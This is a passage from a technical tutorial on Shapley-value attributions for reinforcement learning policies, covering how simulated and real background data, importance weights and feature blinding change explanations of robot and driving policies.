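| both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the arrow | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of the distance | 0.25 | 0 |

The vehicle, the sign and the turn are the same in the simulation and in the real city, but the attributions differ. In the simulation, a distance of 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so either feature is enough to predict the turn and the attribution is split between them. In the real city, the distance doesn't help predict the turn, so its attribution is zero.

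Marginal attribution would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0 in both simulation and reality, because it ignores the link between the two features. But its scores still depend on the environment. If three quarters of the real signs pointed right, the vehicle would turn right 75% of the time, and the arrow's score would fall to 0.25. Beechey and colleagues define a marginal version of SVERL that also averages over visited states. They criticize earlier work that applied SHAP to action probabilities without specifying which distribution of states it used, since this probably led people to misread the scores.

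Scores for the return can also depend on what would happen after actions the policy never takes. At the first junction, the arrow scored zero for the return because both turns led to the destination. Suppose road works in the real city turn the left road into a dead end, where the trip ends with a return of −1. If the vehicle still turned at random without the arrow, it would now earn an average of 3.5 instead of 8, so the arrow would score 4.5. But the vehicle always turns right there when it sees the arrow, so its recorded runs would look the same as before. The explanation of the return can therefore differ between simulation and reality even when the recordings are identical, though the explanation of the action would not.

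### Three sources of divergence

For explanations of the action, the scores of an unchanged policy can differ between a simulator and a machine for three reasons:

- Explained states: the policy gets into different situations, so there are different actions to explain.
- Background data: the engineer explains the same state but compares it with different recorded states.
- Sensors: the situation is physically the same, but the policy receives different numbers.

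*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) helps connect these to their causes. It divides each step of a run into five components, any of which can change between training and deployment. Unlike the four-part definition of the sim-to-real gap, it treats the starting states and the way the policy is implemented as separate components.

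| What changes | Example on the lever rig | Effect on attributions of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The lever's base is always in the same place | Different explained states and background |
| Observation | The contact sensor responds late | Different numbers for the same situation |
| Policy implementation | The network runs at lower numerical precision | A slightly different function to explain |
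| Transitions | The lever turns more easily | Different explained states and background |
| Reward | A new penalty for collisions | None, unless training continues |

The policy-implementation row covers cases where a supposedly unchanged policy may differ between simulation and the robot. Engineers often compress a network to fit on a robot's small computer. Feeding the same saved inputs to the original and compressed networks shows whether their actions still agree.

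The causes also affect one another. A contact sensor that responds late changes the policy's input, so the policy commands a different movement and the arm ends up somewhere else. Later recorded states then differ too. A fault in a single sensor can therefore change both the explained states and the background within a few steps.

Differences can also hide each other by canceling out. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. After a change, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera mirrors the image, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. An engineer who computed attributions from these first images would get the same scores before and after the change, even though the same image now means the opposite. The error would become visible only when the agent moved and the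 image shifted the wrong way.

### The same state with a real background

The policy from the earlier worked example, a = 0.6e + 0.4ec, shows how the background alone can affect attribution scores. In the state (1, 1), the simulated background gave 0.65 for the angle error e and 0.10 for the contact signal c.

Now suppose the background comes from the physical arm. It reaches the lever more slowly, so its recorded states, (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), have larger errors and no contact.

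| Features present | States fed to the policy | Commands | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| e | (1, 0) twice | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.75 |
| both | (1, 1) twice | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two scores are

φ_e = (0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.20
φ_c = (0.30 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.35

The ranking has reversed, although the policy, the state and the command are the same. With the simulated background, the error seemed more than six times as important as contact, and now contact seems nearly twice as important as the error.

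The explanations differ because a Shapley score reflects how unusual a feature's value is, as well as how strongly the policy responds to it. An error of 1 is far above the simulated average of 0.25 but not much above the real average of 0.75. Contact occurs in half of the simulated states but none of the real ones, so it is more unusual in reality.

The two results answer different questions, so both are valid. The simulated background explains why the command is higher than its average in simulation (0.25), while the real background explains why it is higher than its average on the physical arm (0.45). An engineer who wants to know what sets this moment apart from the arm's normal operation needs the real background. One who wants to know why the real arm behaves differently from the simulated one would do better to explain real states against the simulated background.

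### What stays the same

Some attributions, such as gradients, don't use recorded background data. A gradient depends only on the network and its input, so it is the same wherever that input occurs. In the state (1, 1), the example policy's gradient is 1.0 for the error and 0.4 for contact, both in the simulator and on the arm.

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has the same property. Recording more runs in the simulator or on the machine won't change the earlier scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the baseline (0, 0). If the engineer uses the average recorded state as the baseline, the scores can differ between the simulator and the machine because their averages differ.

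A fixed baseline eliminates only the effect of the background. If the real contact sensor misses the touch, the policy receives (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the scores become 0.6 for the error and 0 for contact. A fixed baseline also doesn't make scores for whole runs comparable, because the simulated and real runs may contain different states. The baseline may also represent different physical states in simulation and reality. If a real joint sensor reads 0.1 when the joint is straight, an input of zero is a straight joint in the simulator but a slightly bent one on the machine.

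### A two-by-two comparison

An engineer can separate the effects by calculating the scores four times, with simulated or real explained states and with a simulated or real background. Suppose that at the same point in the task, when the simulated state is (1, 1), the real arm records (1, 0). The example policy then gets these scores:

| | Simulated background | Real background |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated state (1, 1) | error 0.65, contact 0.10 | error 0.20, contact 0.35 |
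| Real state (1, 0) | error 0.50, contact −0.15 | error 0.15, contact 0 |

Going across a row changes only the background, and going down a column changes only the explained state. Both change between the top left (simulation) and the bottom right (reality), so comparing only those two cells hides two large effects on the contact score that mostly cancel each other out. The score falls only from 0.10 to 0 between those cells, but replacing only the background raises it by 0.25, and replacing only the explained state lowers it by 0.25.

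The two effects also aren't additive. If they were, replacing both would leave the contact score at 0.10, but the score falls to 0 because contact never varies in the real states.

A full comparison would use many explained states from each source. The mean absolute scores then rank the features in each of the four cases, but the signed averages are also useful. Beechey and colleagues prove for conditional attribution that a feature's score for an action averages exactly zero over the states the policy visits, provided the background states have the same distribution. The result also holds for marginal attribution. Swapping the explained and background states replaces S with the set of all the other features, but doesn't change the average over all pairs of states. v(S) therefore has the same average for both sets, and the terms in the Shapley formula cancel in pairs.

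When the explained states and the background come from different places, the averages no longer have to be zero, and they become informative. In the example, the average command is 0.25 in simulation and 0.45 on the real arm. Explaining both real states against the simulated background gives these scores:

| | Error | Contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real state (0.5, 0) | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
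| Real state (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.325 | −0.125 | 0.20 |

The real arm's average command is 0.20 higher. Its larger errors account for an increase of 0.325, and the missing contact accounts for a decrease of 0.125. An engineer could use such a table to see which differences between the two sets of recordings affect the policy's commands. Comparing two separate rankings can't show this.

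The four calculations still don't show whether a difference comes from the sensors or from the situations the arm is in. A real state of (1, 0) could mean that the gripper hasn't reached the lever, or that it has and the sensor missed it. The engineer can check by measuring where the real arm and lever are, putting the simulated ones in the same positions, and recording what the simulated sensors report. If they report (1, 1), the difference comes from the real sensor. If they report (1, 0), the real arm was in a different situation. The scores of these simulated copies would form a third row in the two-by-two table.

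It would also help to check how much the rankings vary among the real runs alone, since a difference between simulation and reality that is no larger than this variation wouldn't show an effect of the simulator.

No published study seems to have filled in all four cells for one reinforcement learning policy. Remman and Lekkas used only real runs, which fill the bottom right cell, and Engelhardt and colleagues used only simulated runs, which fill the top left. The closest evidence comes from studies that put simulated and real camera images through the same network.

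### Evidence from a model town

Two of these studies used Duckietown, a model town where small two-wheeled robots drive on two-lane roads. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020), Kalapos, Gór and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to keep to the right-hand lane, using only images from a forward-facing camera. They highlighted the image regions that produced high activations throughout the network. The lane markings stood out in both simulated and real images, as the researchers expected.

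This is encouraging, but Kalapos and colleagues present it only as an illustration, with a few example images and no measurement of how similar the maps are. High activation also doesn't show whether a marking made the robot steer left or right, or how strongly, so two maps could both highlight the lane even if the robot responded to it differently.

The driving results show why a few images may not be enough to explain a policy. One version, trained with random variations in lighting, textures, camera settings and vehicle dynamics, covered an average of 15.6 m on the real track and 15.5 m in a matching simulation. But only 7.0 m of the real distance was in the correct lane, because the robot tended to drift into the left lane in sharp turns before returning. The policy therefore acted on many real images taken from the wrong lane, and an explanation based only on images from the correct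 lane would leave out the behaviour that most needs explaining.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three driving policies trained only in simulation. One had standard training, one trained with random changes to the images, and the third used a new method called XFD. Yao and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to each policy on the same simulated and real images. They also tested each policy on two track layouts, with 10 runs per layout.

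| Policy | Real distance as a share of simulated distance, first layout | Same, second layout | Attributions on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13% | 19% | Partly shifted away from the lane |
| Random image changes | 39% | 32% | Scattered, with some on the background |
| XFD | 90% | 90% | Concentrated on lane boundaries and the road |

The distances are for driving without obstacles. The policy whose attributions moved off the lane also lost the most performance, which suggests that the real images led it to rely on different features. If DeepLIFT used the same reference image throughout, background data can't explain the shift. The remaining explanations are the scenes and the camera, whose effects are hard to separate unless the simulated and real images show the same stretch of road from the same position. Yao and colleagues tracked the real robot with a motion-capture system.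 With similar recordings, an engineer could place a simulated robot in the same positions and compare matching images.

The result for XFD is harder to interpret because its training also used DeepLIFT. The method takes a trained policy as a teacher and calculates which parts of each image the teacher relies on. It then alters the brightness, contrast and texture of the other parts, and penalizes the new policy if its attributions on the altered image differ from the teacher's. The new policy was therefore trained partly to keep its attributions stable. This stability may have helped it drive well on the real track, but the stable maps aren't independent evidence that stability helped.

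Each policy receives an image and five numbers that describe its navigation state, and a heat map of the image can't show how much the numbers contributed. Yao and colleagues caution that a plausible map doesn't guarantee successful driving.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Judging the similarity of maps by eye is unreliable, so some researchers have measured it. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) replayed the same arm movement in reality and in REALM, their simulated benchmark for robot arms. They fed both videos to π0, a robot control model that takes images and written instructions, and compared its attention maps, which show how heavily the model weights each patch of an image. Over about 280 frames, the average cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means that the maps have the same pattern.

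Replaying one movement is a good way to isolate the effect of the camera, because the arm goes through the same positions both times. This works only if the simulated arm follows the real one. Sedlacek and colleagues adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real one much more closely than it did with the default controller.

It's less clear what a similarity of 0.85 means. Attention weights are never negative, so even quite different maps can have a high cosine similarity. For example, suppose an image has four patches, and the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in reality but 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in simulation. The most important patch has changed, yet the similarity is 0.86. A patch can also have a large attention weight without affecting the action much, so attention isn't the same as attribution. And π0 learned from recorded robot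 data rather than by reinforcement learning.

A reference value from two sets of real images would make such a number easier to interpret. Park, Pahk and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations*, included one. They compared images from a real test road with images from a simulated copy of it, a second set of real images, and random noise. A generative network had made one set of the simulated images look more realistic. The similarities in three layers of the network they studied were:

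| Compared with the real test road | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Simulated images, made more realistic | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Simulated images, unaltered | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Random noise | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the third and fourth layers, the unaltered simulated images were clearly less similar to the real road than other real images, but making them realistic removed most of this difference. In the second layer, the unaltered images were more similar to the real road than the realistic ones. Park and colleagues think this layer is less reliable because it has learned less about lanes. Even random noise had a similarity of 0.73 there, so a value that seems high may not mean much.

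These results don't transfer directly to policies. The network marks lanes in images but doesn't drive, and the roads had no other vehicles. The measure also compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness, not where those pixels are. Comparing a map that highlights the lane with one that highlights an equally large patch of sky could therefore give a perfect score.

Maps can also be similar in simulation and reality but uninformative in both. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) compared networks that turn images into features for robot control. The best of them focused sharply on the gripper and the objects in both simulated and real images, while the worst had no clear focus in any image.

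### How large the gap can be

A benchmark from 2026 shows how far a policy's behaviour can change when only its camera image does. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, used the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained an agent on 10 million steps of the simulated game and then tested it in three set-ups, with 100 games in each:

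| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 |
| Real camera pointed at the screen, but the game waits for each action | 0.006 |
| Real camera and keyboard signals, and the game doesn't wait | 0.02 |

On this scale, a player who acts at random scores 0 and an average person scores 1. The agent fell from more than 11 times the human level to almost random play. Delays can't explain the drop in the second set-up, because the game still waited for each action. The camera image was somewhat distorted, darker, blurred and off in colour, but a person could still have played from it.

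Zhou and colleagues didn't calculate attributions, but their results suggest that changing the sensor alone would have changed both the explained states and the background. In simulation, most of the recorded states would come from long games in which the agent had already broken many bricks. With the camera, the agent would soon lose the ball, so most of the records would show a nearly complete wall. A faithful explanation of the simulated games would therefore be about situations that the agent hardly ever reached with the camera.

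The gap is sometimes smaller. The agent had no preparation for real images. The Duckietown policies trained on varied images lost much less, and XFD kept 90% of its distance.

Training on real images doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent with the camera in place, and its score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 when they moved the crop of the camera image up by 5 pixels. The same shift reduced the score of an agent trained in the full real set-up from 0.49 to 0.02. Real recordings can therefore become as misleading as simulated ones if somebody bumps the camera after the engineer records them.

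## Can other data stand in for missing real runs?

A newly deployed policy often has few real runs of its own, but there may be plenty of related data. The training software may have stored the steps the policy learned from in a replay buffer. Earlier versions of the policy may have run on the same machine, and a simulator can produce as many runs as the engineer wants.

In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) took policies trained in simulation and continued training them on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car, in more than 100 runs. The arm's policy often failed to grasp its cube at first, but succeeded almost every time after roughly ten minutes of further training. The data recorded by then would be a mixture, with most steps coming from the simulator or from earlier versions of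 the policy.

Old data did no lasting harm to the training because As and colleagues gradually reduced its share of the steps that the algorithm learned from, starting at half and ending at zero. They did this because the simulator's physics didn't match the real machine's. But an attribution has no later stage in which the old states drop out, so if they are in the background, they affect every score.

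### How FastSVERL works

FastSVERL, the method that Beechey and Şimşek developed to approximate SVERL's conditional scores, can learn from old data. It trains two neural networks as follows:

1. Record states that the policy visits.
2. Train the first network to estimate v(S), the average probability of an action when only the features in S are present. For each training example, draw a recorded state, an action and a subset S at random. Replace the features outside S with a value that never occurs, and ask the network to predict the probability that the policy gives the action in the complete state.
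3. Train the second network to output one score per feature. For random subsets, drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, the scores of the features in S should add up to v(S) − v(none).
4. Compare the sum of all the scores with the correct total, and divide any difference equally among the features.

The first network can't get every prediction right, because different states look the same once some of their features are hidden. The best it can do is predict the average of the correct predictions for those states, which is v(S). What it learns therefore depends on the recorded states, and for the road signs it would learn different values from the simulated route than from the real city.

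Beechey and Şimşek tested the method mainly in Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In the smallest version, Mastermind-222, the agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code, where each letter is A or B. The state has eight features: two letters and two clues for each guess. There are only 53 states, so a computer can calculate the exact values for comparison. With data from the policy itself, the networks' mean squared error fell below 0.01, although errors in the first network carried over into the second.

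The largest version has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates as in two somewhat smaller versions, but nobody can calculate the exact scores for a game of this size, so the accuracy is unknown.

To test old data, Beechey and Şimşek trained the first network in three ways: on states from the final policy, on states from the agent's training buffer, and on the same buffer with a weight for each step. Over 20 runs, the weights lowered the error, but it remained higher than with data from the final policy. The result was similar when the network learned to explain the predicted return. Both tests measured the error in v(S), not in the final scores.

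They also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. A robot that keeps learning after deployment would need similarly frequent explanation updates, or its explanations would describe a policy it no longer uses.

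### What the weights can correct

The weight of a recorded step is

weight = π(s, a) / π_old(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action taken there, π is the policy to be explained and π_old is the policy that took the action. An action that the new policy prefers counts more, and an action that it avoids counts less.

Beechey and Şimşek start their derivation from a different weight, p_new(s) / p_buffer(s), which is the frequency of state s under the new policy divided by its frequency in the buffer. This weight would correct the mismatch exactly, but neither frequency is known, so they approximate the weight with the ratio of action probabilities.

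The substitute has a serious weakness. Its average in any given state is

Σ π_old(s, a) × π(s, a) / π_old(s, a) = Σ π(s, a) = 1

where the sums cover all the actions, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one takes. The error that the first network minimizes depends on the state and not on the action the old agent took there. With enough data, the weights in each state therefore average out to 1, and every state counts as much as it did before.

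Suppose, for example, that an arm makes two moves per run. On the first move, it pushes or waits, and only pushing brings it into contact with the lever. The old policy pushes half the time and the new one 90% of the time. On the second move, both policies act the same way. The table shows the visits in 100 runs.

| State | Old policy | Old policy, weighted | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
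| Contact | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| No contact | 50 | 50 | 10 |

On the first move, the 50 pushes each have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the 50 waits each have a weight of 0.2, so the weights still total 100. On the second move, every weight is 1. The contact signal c therefore still averages 0.25 over all steps, although it averages 0.45 under the new policy. If the gripper command is 0.4c, contact gets a score of 0.30 with the weighted old data and 0.22 with the new policy's own data.

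The ratio of action probabilities suits averages that depend on the action, such as the average reward for one move from the start. It corrects how often each action appears in a given state, but not how often that state appears in the data.

Two effects might explain why the weights lowered the error in Mastermind. First, Beechey and Şimşek divide the weights in each batch of training examples by their sum, which makes steps from early, random policies count slightly less and so helps a little. For example, suppose the final policy always makes the same one of four guesses in some state. A step recorded there under random guessing has a weight of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the other weights in a batch of 100 add up to 99, this step's average share of the total is 1/103, compared with 1/100 for a step that always has a weight of 1. Second, some old policies may never have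 taken the action the final one prefers. The average weight in such states would be below 1, so the weights would favour states where the old and final policies agree. The published results don't show whether either effect was large enough to explain the improvement.

A test in a grid world with seven states also suggests that the raw weights add mostly noise. Without the division, the weights gave a larger error than no weights, but with it they gave the lowest error of the three options for old data. Limiting the weights to a range around 1, a common way to reduce noise, made the results worse.

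### The weights that would work for old policies

In the arm example, the right weight for each state is the weight of the move before it. Contact follows a push, which has a weight of 1.8, and 50 × 1.8 = 90. A state without contact follows a wait, which has a weight of 0.2, and 50 × 0.2 = 10. In longer runs, the weight of a state is the product of the ratios for all the actions that led to it.

These products can become extreme. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of an old policy that picks one of two actions at random and a new one that always picks the same action. After 10 steps, only one run in 1,024 matches the new policy on average. That run has a weight of 1,024, and all the others have 0. The problem is worse for robots whose deployed policy outputs one exact command for each motor, because an earlier version would almost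 never have given the same command.

*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by averaging the products over all visits to the same state. Where states rarely repeat, it trains a network to predict this average. In simulated control tasks, its estimates of a policy's return were at least as accurate as those of the best existing methods of this kind, but the best settings varied with the discount factor. The method also discounts later steps, so its weights estimate slightly different visit frequencies from those SVERL uses. It also requires every state the new policy visits to occur in the old data.

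### Why the weights can't turn simulated runs into real ones

All of these weights assume that the old and new runs come from the same environment. The probability of a run depends on the policy, which chooses the actions, and on the environment, which determines what happens next. If the environment is the same, its part cancels out of the ratio. If the old runs come from a simulator, it doesn't, and the weight of a state becomes the product over all earlier steps of

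[ π(s, a) / π_old(s, a) ] × [ p_real(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a) ]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the runs also start differently, the product needs another ratio for the starting states.

FastSVERL's weight doesn't include the second bracket, so if the deployed policy produced the simulated runs, the two action probabilities are the same and every weight is 1, however inaccurate the simulator is. In the lever study, for example, the weights would leave the simulated data unchanged, even though only the real arm overshot.

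Classifiers, networks trained to tell two kinds of data apart, can estimate the missing bracket. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) uses two of them for a policy that decides how long buses should wait at stops. One takes a state, an action, the next state and the elapsed time, and predicts whether they came from the operating log or the simulator. The other makes the same prediction from only the state and the action. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's gives an estimate of the logarithm of the bracket. The study used this estimate only to diagnose the mismatch, not to weight the training data.

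Even a perfect estimate of the ratio may be useless if the physics has little randomness. If a push always moves the simulated lever by 0.30 radians and the real one by 0.35, the real arm never produces the simulated result, so the ratio is 0 for every simulated push.

### What would be needed

Comparing how often states occur is usually better than multiplying ratios along each run. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described the ratio of state frequencies as a way to correct data from an old policy, and *Experience Replay with Likelihood-Free Importance Weights* uses an estimate of this ratio to reweight a replay buffer.

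Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) estimate such a ratio between real and simulated data in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*. They train a classifier on state-action pairs, then divide the probability that a pair is real by the probability that it is simulated. If the classifier was trained on equal amounts of both and gives a pair an 80% probability of being real, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. An engineer explaining a policy that produced both sets of runs could compare the states alone.

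But the classifier needs real data, which is exactly what the engineer is short of. With five real lever runs, it could simply learn to recognize the five target angles and give very large weights to the few simulated states that resemble them. Two checks can reveal such problems. Correct weights average 1 over the simulated data, so an average far from 1 points to a bad estimate. The engineer can also calculate roughly how many unweighted states the weighted ones are worth:

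effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 990 of 1,000 simulated states have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 90.1, the average weight is 1, but the effective sample size is only about 12.

Hemo and colleagues leave out simulated data with very large weights to keep their estimates stable. They can do this because their method estimates returns from real data and uses the simulator only to reduce noise. Leaving out states with very large weights from a reweighted background would remove the situations that are common on the real machine but rare in the simulator, which are probably the ones the engineer most needs.

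Reweighting the data can't add states that are missing from it. For example, the lever arm's simulated test runs contain no overshoots to give more weight to. The training buffer might be more useful, since early versions of the policy were clumsier and probably pushed the lever too far many times. But an overshoot caused by a bad command may look different from one caused by an unusually loose lever.

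Simulated data can also help without any weights if the engineer has matching pairs of real and simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such pairs to estimate how well a policy performs. In one experiment, 60 real trials had an average result of 0.246, their simulated counterparts 0.188, and 700 additional simulated trials 0.174. Adding the average difference between the pairs to the result of the additional trials gives

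0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

The variance of the differences was about half that of the real results (0.054 instead of 0.104), so the 60 pairs were about as informative as 115 real trials. This works only if real and simulated results rise and fall together. In another experiment, their correlation was about zero, and the differences had twice the variance of the real results.

An engineer could correct a feature's average absolute score in the same way, using the same background for both runs in each pair. The lever study has five suitable pairs, probably too few to tell whether the simulated scores correlate with the real ones.

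FastSVERL would need more work before anyone could rely on it for a robot. Beechey and Şimşek tested it only in games and grid worlds with discrete states and actions. They caution that when states are continuous and have many features, a buffer contains only sparse data on how often each state occurs, and they suggest training another network to fill the gaps. They also say user studies and practical deployment are essential for finding out when the approximations become unreliable.

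### Explaining the training instead of the policy

SHAP can also be used to study which training choices produce policies that still work in a new environment, a question that avoids the shortage of real runs. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 policies for four simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. They used four learning algorithms and varied four settings of each, including the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. They trained each policy in either MuJoCo or PyBullet and tested it in the other simulator. They defined the generalization gap as the return in the training simulator minus the return in the test simulator.

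Kong and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts the gap from the algorithm and its settings, and used SHAP to explain the model's predictions. High learning rates and low discount factors mostly went with smaller gaps. The model predicted the smallest gap, −414, for the A2C algorithm with a high learning rate and a low discount factor. It predicted the largest, 1,794, for SAC with a low learning rate and a high discount factor.

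To check these predictions, Kong and colleagues looked up the most similar policies they had actually trained, one for each task and direction of transfer. The average gaps were −133 for A2C and 1,224 for SAC. They write that the direction was right in every case, but two of the eight A2C gaps were positive. A single result of −816 also accounts for most of the A2C average, and the other seven average about −35.

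A small gap doesn't mean that a policy is good. A policy that earns 100 in one simulator and 90 in the other has a much smaller gap than one that earns 3,000 and 2,000, but the second is far better in both. Some of the A2C policies may have had small gaps because they had learned little. An engineer should look at the return in the new environment as well as the gap. The study didn't include a real robot, so it doesn't show whether the same settings would help a policy move from a simulated robot to a real one.

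These scores can't explain a policy's decisions, because the "features" are training settings and the output is a difference between two returns. A policy's learning rate, for example, is the same in every state, so it can't explain why the robot bent its knee at one moment and straightened it at the next, or whether the robot was responding to a joint angle or to its speed. If an engineer uses the scores to choose better settings and retrains, the result is a new policy, and explaining its decisions requires states from its own runs.

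## Does a large attribution mean that the agent needs the feature?

A feature can have a large attribution even if the agent doesn't need it to succeed, like the arrow at the first junction in the road sign example. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a robot may need a feature to stay upright even if that feature barely changes the commands.

### Hiding one feature at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues tested how well attributions predict need, using the same six simulated tasks as in their background-size experiment. They hid one feature at a time from a trained agent, which they call blinding, and measured its return. For each task they did the following:

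1. They took 1,000 background states from 10 episodes and used KernelSHAP to explain 1,000 states from 10 other episodes.
2. They combined the scores into one importance value per feature, with the formula that divides by each action's spread.
3. They replaced one feature with its average over the explained states, at every step, and ran the agent for 100 episodes.
4. They repeated this for every feature and calculated the correlation between the importance values and the average returns.

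| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs) | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the return falls in a straight line as the hidden feature's importance rises. Importance accounts for 83% of the variation in return between features for Swimmer, but only 28% for HalfCheetah. The correlation for Swimmer is uncertain because it comes from eight points, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.57 to −0.98.

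Hiding any one of Hopper's 11 features ruined the agent's performance, and the drop was almost the same each time, so there were hardly any differences for the importance values to predict. The Hopper result therefore doesn't mean that the features are unimportant.

Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the cases in which a feature had low importance but hiding it greatly reduced performance. In all of them, the robot fell over, or a feature left its permitted range and the simulator ended the episode. They suspect that such mismatches are more likely in tasks where a small error can cause a sudden failure. Swimmer fits this explanation because it can't fall. But the lander can crash and Walker2d can fall, and both have stronger correlations than HalfCheetah, so the risk of sudden failure can't be the whole explanation. Engelhardt and colleagues also suggest that the mismatches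 may occur because SHAP handles interactions between features badly.

The average return can also hide differences between individual runs. Without the angle of its front tip, Swimmer either did very well or stopped moving, so its average return fell between the two outcomes and described neither. To swim, it has to move its rear joint to the side opposite the tip. The tip's angular velocity is zero at both ends of its swing, so without the angle the agent couldn't tell which side the tip was on and had to guess.

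### How a vital feature can get a tiny score

A simple walking robot shows how the mismatch can arise. Suppose the command to one joint is

a = 0.5s − 0.2θ

where s is a rhythm that swings between −1 and 1, and θ is how far the body leans, in radians. Left alone, the lean grows by 10% per time step. The second term of the command reduces it by 0.2θ, and the rhythm doesn't affect it. The lean at the next step is therefore

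1.1θ − 0.2θ = 0.9θ

and any small lean soon disappears.

In the recorded runs, the lean averages zero and never exceeds 0.01 radians. The command is a weighted sum, so the lean's marginal score is at most 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, while the rhythm scores up to 0.5, 250 times as much. Without the rhythm, the robot would only stand still. But if an engineer replaces the lean with its average of zero, the policy no longer corrects the robot's actual lean. A lean of 0.01 radians then grows to more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in 42 steps, and the robot falls.

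The lean scores so low because the policy controls it so well that it stays nearly constant. The same happens with the lever's base, but there the test rig keeps the feature nearly constant.

Explaining the return instead of the action might not solve the problem. Engelhardt and colleagues mention this option but leave it for later because it takes more computation. In Beechey and colleagues' version, the agent lacks the feature only in the state being explained. If the walking robot lost its lean reading for a single step, the lean would be 0.011 radians instead of 0.009, and the policy would correct it from the next step on, so the lean would get a score near zero for the return too. Blinding causes the fall because the reading is missing at every step and the errors add up.

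### Hiding several features together

Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several features at once frequently led to a complete breakdown, even when the agent could do without each of them individually.

Redundant sensors can produce this result. Suppose the walking robot has two lean sensors with identical readings, and the policy subtracts 0.15 times each reading from the lean.

| Hidden | Lean at the next step | Result |
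|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.80θ | Stays upright |
| Either sensor | 0.95θ | Stays upright, but recovers more slowly |
| Both sensors | 1.10θ | Falls |

To find out whether a robot can manage without a set of sensors, an engineer has to hide the whole set at once. Hiding one sensor at a time could lead the engineer to remove two sensors when the robot needs at least one of them. With 11 features there are 55 pairs and 165 sets of three, so it makes sense to start with sensors that could fail together because they share a cable, a power supply or a circuit board.

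### Blinding and retraining answer different questions

To find out whether Hopper's collapse came from the task or from the particular agent, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each with one feature fixed at zero during both training and testing. Most earned around 3,000 or more, but those without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the angular velocity of the foot did worse. None matched the 3,660 earned by the agent with all features.

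Most of Hopper's features are therefore useful but not essential for the task. The original agent collapsed without them because it had learned to rely on them, but a new agent can learn to get the same information in other ways. For example, while the foot is on the ground, the angles of the body largely determine the torso's height, so an agent that never sees the height can learn to infer it.

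Blinding also gives the agent a false reading instead of no reading. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to interpret a fixed placeholder as an unknown value unless it was trained to. When the walking robot's lean is fixed at zero, the policy responds as if the robot were upright. When Hopper's height stays at its average while its joints move, the policy may receive combinations of readings that never occurred in training. Some of the loss may come from these contradictions rather than from the missing information.

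Retraining avoids this problem, because the new agent can learn to ignore a constant. But Beechey and colleagues object that retraining doesn't show how the original agent would act without the feature, since the new agent solves a different problem and may find a different solution. Training may also fail if the remaining features contain too little information about the state.

| | Blinding | Retraining |
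|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this agent rely on the feature? | Can a new agent succeed without it? |
| Policy tested | The existing one | A new one |
| Hopper | Collapse, whichever feature is missing | A return of about 3,000 or more for most features |
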